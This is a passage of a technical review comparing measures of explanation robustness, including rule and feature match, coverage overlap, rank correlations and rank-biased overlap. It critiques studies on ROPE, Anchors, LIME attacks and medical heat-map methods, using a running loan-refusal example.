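| Age 21 or younger | 22 or younger | 40 | 50 |

Rule match is 0, the worst possible score, because no rule kept its exact wording. But the explanations are still closely related, since at most 11 of the 1,000 decisions differ. Feature match is 3, the best possible score for these sets, but it can miss large differences. It would still be 3 if the rebuilt rules denied loans to older people with high incomes and no debts.

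How often thresholds shift like this depends on how a method makes its rules. Lakkaraju and colleagues choose their rules from a collection of candidate conditions, so exact repeats are quite possible if the collection stays the same. A method that computes new thresholds from each dataset will rarely produce the same one twice.

### Why a raw count needs the size of the sets

A rule match of 4 could mean four rules out of four or four out of forty, and larger explanations have more chances to match. Suppose a known rule set has 8 rules. One explanation has 8 rules and shares 4 with the known set, while another has 20 and shares 5. The second has the higher rule match, but the first has the higher Jaccard index (4/12 = 0.33, compared with 5/23 = 0.22).

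Ramon and colleagues use the Jaccard version for features when they compare rules learned from different samples. The loan rules score 3/3 = 1. If the rebuilt set had a fourth rule about time in the current job, the index would fall to 3/4, but feature match would stay at 3.

Ramon and colleagues also had to decide when two slightly different features should count as the same. Some of their rules use groups of related features, such as Facebook pages on one topic, and software recomputes these groups for each sample. They treat two groups as the same if the Jaccard index of their 20 most important members exceeds 0.5, which requires at least 14 shared members. A tester could similarly treat two close thresholds as the same, but would have to set a separate tolerance for each feature, because a year of age matters more than a euro of income.

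### Recovering a known set of rules

Lakkaraju and colleagues first used the two counts to test faithfulness, that is, whether explanations were correct. Because nobody normally knows the right explanation of a complex model, they trained models simple enough to serve as their own explanation, including a rule set that labels defendants on bail as high or low risk. Their data cover 31,000 defendants from two US states. They trained the rule set on one state's defendants, built explanations of it from the other state's, and counted how many of the original rules and features each explanation contained.

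They compared their own method, ROPE, with MUSE, an earlier method that describes a whole model with rules. ROPE looks for the explanation that holds up best when the data shift, and it can produce one rule set for everybody or a separate one for each subgroup of defendants. When there were several sets, they weighted each set's count by the share of defendants it applies to. In a second version of the test, the known model also had a separate rule set for each subgroup.

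| Explanation | Rule match, one known set | Feature match, one known set | Rule match, several known sets | Feature match, several known sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MUSE | 4.39 | 11.81 | 4.42 | 9.23 |
| ROPE, one rule set | 6.23 | 15.87 | 4.78 | 11.23 |
| ROPE, one set per subgroup | 6.25 | 16.18 | 7.09 | 16.78 |

Both versions of ROPE recovered about 42% more rules than MUSE when the explanations were compared with one known set of rules. When there were several known sets, the version of ROPE that produces a single set recovered only 8% more than MUSE, probably because one set cannot reproduce several different ones.

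The researchers tried to keep the explanations similar in size, which makes the comparison between methods fairer, but the results don't include the size of the known rule set. Without that total, we can't tell whether recovering 6 rules is excellent, as it would be out of 7, or poor, as it would be out of 60. The 6.23 is presumably an average over repeated runs, because two single rule sets can only share a whole number of rules.

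A third measure, coefficient mismatch, was used for linear models. It is the Euclidean distance between the explanation's weights and the model's, so lower is better. ROPE scored 2.69 with one linear formula and 2.70 with several, compared with 4.28 for SHAP and 4.37 for LIME. When the known model had a separate formula for each subgroup, ROPE scored 4.73 with one formula, only slightly better than SHAP's 4.96, but 2.93 with several.

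### Rebuilding the explanation from noisy data

Lakkaraju and colleagues used the same three measures to test stability. They kept each model fixed and compared the explanations that each method built from clean and noisy versions of 5,000 synthetic points. The two explanations from ROPE were 18.21% to 21.08% more similar to each other than those from LIME, SHAP or MUSE.

That range covers both linear and rule-based explanations, so it pools coefficient mismatch with rule match and feature match, and there is no separate figure for rule match. An improvement of 20% could mean 6 shared rules instead of 5, or a distance of 4 instead of 5, and these gains are not equivalent. Without the underlying scores, we also can't tell whether ROPE's rules mostly stayed the same under the noise or mostly changed.

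The noise was larger than the word "small" suggests. Its variance was 0.2, a standard deviation of about 0.45, while each feature in the basic version of the synthetic data has a standard deviation of 1. The researchers also assigned the labels at random, so the models had no real pattern to learn. If there were a real pattern, the rules might change less under noise, or the gap between methods might be different.

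Some of the change could have appeared without any noise in the data, because LIME draws random samples, and so does ROPE when it builds rules. Lakkaraju and colleagues report no run on unchanged data that would show how much of the change comes from this sampling.

### Counting distinct rules

Amoukou and Brunel (2021), in *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules*, did include such a run. They studied rules that explain a single prediction, and measured robustness by counting the different rules a method gives for one case and its near-copies, so a perfectly robust method would give only one.

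The paper tests Anchors, which the inventors of LIME published in 2018, and proposes an alternative called the sufficient rule. Anchors searches for a rule under which the model nearly always gives the same prediction in the neighbourhood of the input. A sufficient rule names a small set of features and a range for each. When those features take any values within their ranges, the prediction stays the same with high probability, typically 90%.

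For each of three datasets they trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees. They then took 100 cases and made 50 noisy copies of each, with noise too small to change the prediction. The average numbers of distinct rules per case were:

| Dataset | Anchors | Sufficient rules |
|---|---|---|
| Compas (criminal defendants) | 10 | 1.5 |
| Nhanesi (a health survey) | 6.83 | 1.1 |
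| Attrition (employees who may leave) | 14 | 1.13 |

When Amoukou and Brunel ran Anchors on Compas without noise, it still gave an average of 7 different rules per case. Changes in the input therefore don't explain all of the variety in the 10 rules found with noise, since most of it appears even when the input stays the same. Anchors samples at random, and they note elsewhere that it is very sensitive to the random seed. Bobek and Nalepa (2023), in *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)*, report the same problem more generally. They show five explanations of one input that differ from run to run, and attribute the differences to the artificial data that rule-based methods generate at random.

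The difference between 10 and 7 is not the number of rules due to noise, because the same rule may turn up in both runs and the count rises with the number of repetitions. The difference is also imprecise. Amoukou and Brunel list a standard deviation of 76 for the 10 rules, which is impossible for a count that cannot exceed 51, so the figure is probably the variance, and the standard deviation would be about 8.7. If both averages come from 100 cases and the runs are independent, the difference of 3 has a standard error of about 1.2. Noise in the input probably adds some variety, but the experiment gives only a rough idea of how much.

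The count also doesn't reflect how often each rule appears. Seven distinct rules in 50 runs could mean that one rule appears 44 times and six others once each, or that all seven appear about equally often. Two randomly chosen runs would agree 77% of the time in the first case and 13% in the second. A tester could compute this agreement for repeated runs on the same input and for runs on different inputs. The difference between the two would isolate the effect of the input much better than comparing counts of distinct rules.

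Amoukou and Brunel used Anchors to explain two neighbouring points from an artificial dataset with 102 features, and got a rule with five conditions for each. The rules share two of the eight features they mention, for a Jaccard index of 0.25, and only one condition is identical. Rule match is 0, as it was for the three loan rules, although these two rules really are very different. This does not prove that the change of input caused the difference, since a second run on the same point might have differed just as much.

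Both points had the same two sufficient rules. Each had two because more than one small set of features can be enough to keep a prediction. A tester who kept only one rule per point could pick a different one for each point and record a change where there was none. The low counts in the table also describe only one trained forest per dataset. The method derives its rules from that forest, so neighbouring inputs often fall into the same region and get exactly the same rule. Growing the forest again from another seed might change the rules, and these counts don't measure that.

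### Comparing the cases that rules cover

A rule can also be compared with another through the cases that meet its conditions. If D1 and D2 are the sets of cases in the data that two rules cover, then

coverage overlap = |D1 ∩ D2| / |D1 ∪ D2|

For the three loan rules this gives 150/150 = 1, 99/100 = 0.99 and 40/50 = 0.80. The one-year change in age counts for more than the changes of one euro, as it should, and the tester doesn't have to choose a tolerance.

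Bobek and Nalepa combine this overlap with two other conditions. They call two rules consistent if they have the same label, share as many features as possible and cover the same cases as far as possible. They wanted to compare rules from different explanation methods, but the same comparison works for rules from before and after a perturbation. Their printed formula for shared features has the union and intersection signs the wrong way round, so it gives 0 for any two rules that each use no feature more than once, even if the rules are identical. Their description in words is clear, so a tester can follow that instead.

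The condition on features matters because two rules can cover exactly the same people without sharing a feature. Their overlap is then 1, although they imply quite different advice for an applicant.

Broad rules also overlap by chance. On the Attrition data, a sufficient rule covers 76% of unseen cases on average, and two unrelated rules that broad would overlap by about 0.61. On Compas, the average coverage is 30%, and the chance overlap would be about 0.18. An overlap of 0.6 is therefore strong evidence of agreement on Compas but almost no evidence of it on Attrition.

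The measure depends on which cases the data contain. If a bank has no past applicants between 60 and 75, the rules "deny if over 60" and "deny if over 75" cover the same people and score 1, but a new applicant aged 70 would meet only the first rule.

In recent work, Geng and colleagues use "coverage" differently, to mean the share of molecules in a class that the rules still label correctly after chemically invalid fragments are removed. This measures how useful one explanation is and does not compare two explanations.

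## Does the choice of measure change the verdict?

The choice of measure changes the verdict for the loan refusal. The table shows how each of the three near-copies scores against the original attribution, A. B rearranges the four minor features, C swaps income and debt, and D triples every weight.

| Measure | B | C | D | Changed most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-1 overlap | 1 | 0 | 1 | C |
| Top-3 overlap | 0.667 | 1 | 1 | B |
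| Spearman's rho | 0.543 | 0.943 | 1 | B |
| Kendall's tau | 0.467 | 0.867 | 1 | B |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.5 | 0.921 | 0.500 | 1 | C |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.9 | 0.923 | 0.900 | 1 | C, narrowly |
| Cosine similarity | 0.961 | 0.964 | 1 | B, barely |
| Pearson correlation | 0.900 | 0.910 | 1 | B, barely |
| SSIM, constants at zero | 0.899 | 0.910 | 0.360 | D |
| Distance divided by the length of A (lower is better) | 0.279 | 0.268 | 2.000 | D |
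| Distance after scaling to sum to 1 (lower is better) | 0.147 | 0.141 | 0 | B, barely |

Suppose a tester accepts an explanation as robust if its similarity to the original is at least 0.8. B fails on rho, tau and top-3 overlap but passes on cosine similarity, Pearson correlation, SSIM and rank-biased overlap. C fails only on top-1 overlap and rank-biased overlap with p = 0.5, and D fails only on SSIM. No measure in the table gives all three a score below 0.8.

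A majority vote among the rows would not help, because several of them measure nearly the same thing. Rho and tau both count changes anywhere in the order, so a third measure of that kind would add another vote against B but no evidence.

### How often does a search find LIME unstable?

*Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (2025) shows how much the choice of measure matters for LIME explanations of text, which give each word a weight. The researchers explained two versions of DistilBERT, a small language model. One classifies tweets, which average 11 words, and the other suggests a diagnosis from patients' descriptions of their symptoms, which average 29. The researchers also planned to use film reviews, but estimated that testing them would take about 125 days of continuous computing.

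Each attack on an explanation replaced words one at a time with close neighbours in meaning, while keeping the predicted class the same. At each step, it made the replacement that most reduced the similarity between the old and new explanations. The attack succeeded once the similarity fell to a set threshold of 30%, 40%, 50% or 60%, so a lower threshold required a larger change.

The nine measures were the Jaccard index, a measure they call Kendall's tau and Spearman's footrule, each with and without the explanation's weights, and rank-biased overlap with three values of p. They attacked 50 texts for every combination of measure, threshold and dataset. The success rates for the symptom texts were:

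| Measure | 30% threshold | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Kendall's tau" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| "Kendall's tau", weighted | 42% | 48% | 72% | 84% |
| Footrule | 18% | 58% | 92% | 100% |
| Footrule, weighted | 4% | 28% | 60% | 94% |
| Jaccard index | 6% | 52% | 98% | 100% |
| Jaccard index, weighted | 0% | 0% | 2% | 14% |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.5 | 6% | 18% | 24% | 24% |
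| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.7 | 2% | 4% | 20% | 30% |
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.9 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 28% |

At the 50% threshold, LIME looks unstable on 2% of the texts by one measure and on all of them by another. The results for tweets were similar. The measures can also differ widely on a single pair of explanations. After the search changed "lot" to "lots" and "vomit" to "puked" in one description of heartburn, the similarity between the original and new explanations was 0.90 by the weighted Jaccard index and 0.10 by "Kendall's tau".

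The researchers conclude that Kendall's tau is far too sensitive for this purpose. But the formula they print counts the positions at which the two lists have different words, whereas Kendall's tau counts pairs of words that change order. If the number of earlier loans moved from last place to first in the bank's explanation, every other feature would drop one place. Their formula would give a similarity of 0, although 10 of the 15 pairs would still be in the same order. Their result is a good reason to avoid counting positions, but it is little evidence about Kendall's tau.

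The thresholds also differ in how hard they are to meet. A Jaccard index of 50% means that two lists of equal length still share two thirds of their words. Some of the drop in the index is automatic, because the features are the words themselves and the attack changes them. If an explanation lists eight words and the attacker replaces two of them, the index falls to 6/10. That counts as a success at the 60% threshold even if LIME gives the new words the same weights as the old ones.

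With rank-biased overlap at p = 0.5, the 50% and 60% thresholds only test whether the most important word has changed. The score is at least 0.69 if that word keeps its place and at most 0.5 if it doesn't. No score can lie between these values, so the two thresholds must give the same success rate, as they do in the table.

The researchers recommend rank-biased overlap as a good balance between measures that react to everything and those that react to almost nothing, though the tester has to adjust p to the threshold. They also see promise in the weighted footrule when the size of the weights matters. Recommending rank-biased overlap is sensible for readers who look only at the top few words, but the success rates alone can't justify it, because a useless measure that always returned 1 would have a success rate of 0%.

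They also make a better argument, based on the quality of the altered texts. In one description of a headache, a single replacement turned "pain relievers" into "agony relievers" and brought the similarity down to 60%. To reach 30%, the search had to replace so many words that the text was barely English. LIME is hardly at fault if its explanation changes when the text is that garbled.

The researchers attribute the near-total success under Kendall's tau mainly to LIME's random sampling. A tester could run LIME several times on the unchanged text and, for each measure, choose a threshold that those runs rarely cross. The thresholds would then be comparable, and a success would be evidence that the new words had caused the change.

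### A better search can reorder the measures

A success rate also depends on how well the search works. *Improving Stability Estimates in Adversarial Explainable AI through Alternate Search Methods* compares the word-by-word search described above with a genetic algorithm, which keeps ten altered versions of a text, discards the worse half, combines and alters the rest, and repeats this for up to ten generations. The genetic algorithm took about three and a half times as long per text.

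With symptom texts and a 30% threshold, the success rates were:

| Measure | Word-by-word search | Genetic algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Rank-biased overlap, p = 0.5 | 9% | 45% |
| Footrule | 18% | 15% |
| Jaccard index | 9% | 5% |

With the simpler search, LIME counts as unstable twice as often under the footrule as under rank-biased overlap, but with the genetic algorithm it counts as unstable three times as often under rank-biased overlap as under the footrule. Some of the low rates for rank-biased overlap in the larger study may therefore reflect a weak search rather than robust explanations. Each setting had only about 20 texts, so one text changes a rate by about five percentage points. One or two texts can't explain the rise from 9% to 45%, but the small falls in the other rows may be due to chance.

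The study also reports the fewest word changes each search needed to overturn an explanation, taken over all texts. Under the weighted footrule at the 30% threshold, the minimum was seven for the simpler search and three for the genetic algorithm. This count is more informative to a user than a success rate, because an explanation that one changed word can overturn is worse than one that takes seven. Under "Kendall's tau", one change was enough at every threshold with either search.

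### Should a synonym count as a change?

If a patient writes "alarmed" instead of "worried" and LIME ranks the new word where it ranked the old one, most readers would say the explanation had stayed the same, but ordinary ranking measures treat the two words as unrelated. *Quantifying True Robustness* (Burger, 2025) follows up an idea from the nine-measure study led by Burger and gives partial credit for synonyms. The credit depends on how close the two words are in a word embedding, which represents each word as a list of numbers so that words with similar uses have similar lists.

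In one example, the attack edits a description of a patient, changing "really sick" to "real sickly" and "worried" to "alarmed". Partial credit raises the Jaccard index from 0.40 to 0.64 and rank-biased overlap (p = 0.7) from 0.48 to 0.89.

He then rescored the attacks on LIME. Averaged over the four thresholds, the success rate on symptom texts fell from 64% to 8% for the Jaccard index, from 67% to 2% for the footrule, and from 18% to 17% for rank-biased overlap with p = 0.5. A second embedding gave almost the same results. With a thesaurus, which treats two words as either synonyms or unrelated, the Jaccard rate fell only to 28%.

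These results probably overstate the benefit of partial credit, although Burger writes that they understate it. The search stopped as soon as the ordinary score reached the threshold, so many attacks succeeded only narrowly. At the 60% threshold, successful attacks on the Jaccard index ended at an average of 0.56. Partial credit raised this average to 0.65, which turned most of the successes into failures. A search guided by the new score would have kept replacing words and would probably have succeeded more often. Burger leaves that test to future work.

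Embeddings can also make a measure overstate how similar two explanations are. The companion study reports an attack that changed "knees" to "hips" in a description of a rash, because the two words are close neighbours in the embedding. A rash on the hips is a different complaint, and a measure that treats the words as near-synonyms would hide the difference. LENS, the measure that Kamath and colleagues proposed for heat maps, tolerates shifts of one or two pixels, which carries a similar risk if a small shift moves the bright area from a tumour to the tissue beside it.

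### Lessons from changing the training seed

*Consolidating Explanation Stability Metrics* (Bogaert, Descampe and Standaert, 2025) compares measures of how much a language model's explanations vary when only the randomness in training changes. These explanations give each word a relevance score. Earlier work used a signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the part of the scores that is stable across training runs with the part that varies.

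They find that this ratio does not reflect the relative relevance of different words well. Correlating each explanation with the mean explanation does this better, but it misses absolute changes in a single word's relevance. They therefore recommend the correlation for comparing many ways of building a model. For examining one model closely, they recommend box plots, which show the spread of each word's scores.

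The trade-off between relative and absolute relevance also applies when the input changes, because it comes from the formulas, not the source of the change. For example, D correlates perfectly with A even though every weight has tripled. The advice to use a single number for broad comparisons and a plot for individual cases also still applies. A bank's auditor who saw a box plot for each feature would notice if the weight of age varied a lot, even if the correlation stayed high.

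The mean explanation is less useful when the input changes, since the tester can compare with the original explanation instead. The mean also introduces a bias if it includes the explanation being tested. Ten unrelated explanations, for example, would each have a correlation of about 0.32 with their mean, because each is a tenth of it. Bogaert and colleagues avoid this bias by using cross-validation to keep the tested explanation out of the mean.

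The comparison is also limited because two models from different training runs may actually rely on different words, while a test that changes only the input uses the same model throughout.

### A ranking of methods that reverses

In the LIME studies, each measure guided its own attack, so different altered texts were scored with each measure. Repetto, Maljkovic and colleagues, in *Evaluating the Robustness of Explainable AI in Medical Image Recognition*, applied several measures to the same heat maps, and changing only the measure reversed the ranking of the explanation methods.

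They tested ten explanation methods on eight networks that classify skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays. They altered the images with lower contrast, JPEG compression or speckle noise, and also with deliberate attacks that kept the predicted label. They compared the heat maps from before and after by Euclidean distance, SSIM and a new spatial measure, which they call convolution density agreement. It averages each pixel with its neighbours in a 3 by 3 window, scales both maps to sum to one, and computes

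agreement = 1 − JSD(P, Q)

P and Q are the two smoothed maps, and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that do not overlap. Because the maps are smoothed, a one-pixel shift in a heat map counts less than it would in a pixel-by-pixel comparison.

For the skin lesions, any two methods are compared 12 times, once for each combination of four networks and three kinds of natural noise. The table shows how many of these comparisons each method won. Grad-CAM++ is a later version of GradCAM, and LibraGrad and AttnLRP are methods for transformers, a newer type of network.

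| Methods compared | By agreement | By SSIM | By distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ and SmoothGrad | Grad-CAM++, 12 to 0 | Grad-CAM++, 7 to 5 | SmoothGrad, 11 to 1 |
| LibraGrad and AttnLRP | LibraGrad, 12 to 0 | AttnLRP, 9 to 3 | AttnLRP, 12 to 0 |

A hospital would pick Grad-CAM++ if it chose its explanation method by agreement, but SmoothGrad if it chose by distance. JPEG compression and speckle noise also made the networks less accurate, so some of the heat maps may have changed for good reason. But lowering the contrast hardly affected accuracy, and the reversal appeared there too. Agreement favoured Grad-CAM++ on all four networks, while distance favoured SmoothGrad on three.

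Repetto and colleagues explain the reversal by the difference between spatial and pixel-level robustness. The scale of the maps may be just as important, because their definition does not divide the distance by the length of the original map. They combined LibraGrad with Grad-CAM++, which produces broad bright areas, so the LibraGrad maps should be broad too. Suppose a broad map has 10,000 pixels with a weight of 1, and noise moves 500 of them elsewhere. The distance is 31.6, although 95% of the map is unchanged. If a fine map has 100 such pixels and all of them move, the distance is 14.1. Dividing by the original length gives 0.32 for the broad map and 1.41 for the fine one, which correctly ranks the fine map as less stable.

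The agreement score has the opposite weakness, because it can be high for unrelated maps. If every weight in two such maps is a random number between 0 and 1, smoothing leaves both nearly flat, and their agreement is about 0.99. In the study, plain gradient maps of skin lesions on one network had an agreement of 0.75 under attack but an SSIM of only 0.29. The researchers take such results to mean that the overall structure often survives, but 0.75 is weak evidence of that without a score for unrelated maps to compare it with.

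Not every result depended on the measure. For the non-transformer networks under deliberate attack, SmoothGrad was the most robust method overall by all three measures. Because the measures have such different weaknesses, this result deserves more confidence than one based on distance or agreement alone.

### Thresholds inside the heat map

The LIME studies apply their thresholds to the final similarity score. Top-k intersection applies one earlier, to select which pixels count as important. Karagoz, Ozcelebi and Meratnia (2026) study the effect of this kind of threshold in *Unpacking the Evaluators*. They compare a heat map with a ground truth, such as the outline of a tumour, rather than with another heat map, so their scores do not measure explanation robustness.

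One study computed each of its metrics in a soft version, which uses all the weights, and a hard version, which normally keeps only the strongest pixels and treats them as equal. It then used each version to rank combinations of explanation method and form of ground truth (a region, its boundary, a box around it or a point). Kendall's tau between the soft and hard rankings was 0.67 for artificial two-dimensional images and 0.42 for both brain scans and artificial three-dimensional objects. For lung scans it was −0.17, so the two rankings were almost unrelated.

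They also varied the share of pixels kept from 1% to 100%. The Hausdorff distance, which depends on how far the outermost points of one shape lie from the other, changed most. Measures of overlap changed moderately. The pointing game was highly stable, but that does not make it a better measure. It only checks whether the strongest pixel lies inside the ground truth, and by definition that pixel is the same whatever share is kept.

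The ground truth stays fixed in these tests, whereas a robustness test applies the threshold to two heat maps that can both change. The effect sizes therefore don't carry over to robustness tests, but the cause is the same. A threshold discards faint areas and treats a pixel just above the limit as equal to the brightest one. Karagoz and colleagues advise testers to use both the thresholded and soft versions and to report how the result varies with the threshold. The same advice suits top-k intersection, where a measure such as cosine similarity takes the place of the soft version.

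### Which measure agrees with people?

If people could reliably judge how similar two explanations are, their judgments could serve as a standard for choosing a measure. A brief search found no study that tests rank correlation, cosine similarity, distance and SSIM together against such judgments. The nearest evidence comes from two papers. Kamath and colleagues ran a survey that favoured LENS over top-k intersection, but they scored the answers generously for LENS. Ghorbani and colleagues remarked that the shift in a heat map's centre of mass matched people's impressions better than their other two measures.

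Other researchers have chosen measures without such a test. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues used four measures to capture a broad notion of similarity, and they described measuring human visual perception as an open area of research. The four were SSIM, two versions of Spearman's rho, and the correlation between histograms of gradients, which record the edge directions in each part of a map. Repetto and colleagues say that their agreement score better reflects how people interpret heat maps, but their experiments compare it only with other formulas.

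The LIME studies rely on human judgement less formally. The companion study argues that people are good at judging explanations of text, and that this helps researchers choose reasonable thresholds. But the researchers chose the thresholds themselves and did not ask a group of readers at what point two explanations stop being alike.

Such a survey would also need to give people a task, because the loan applicant and the auditor would disagree about how similar A and B are.
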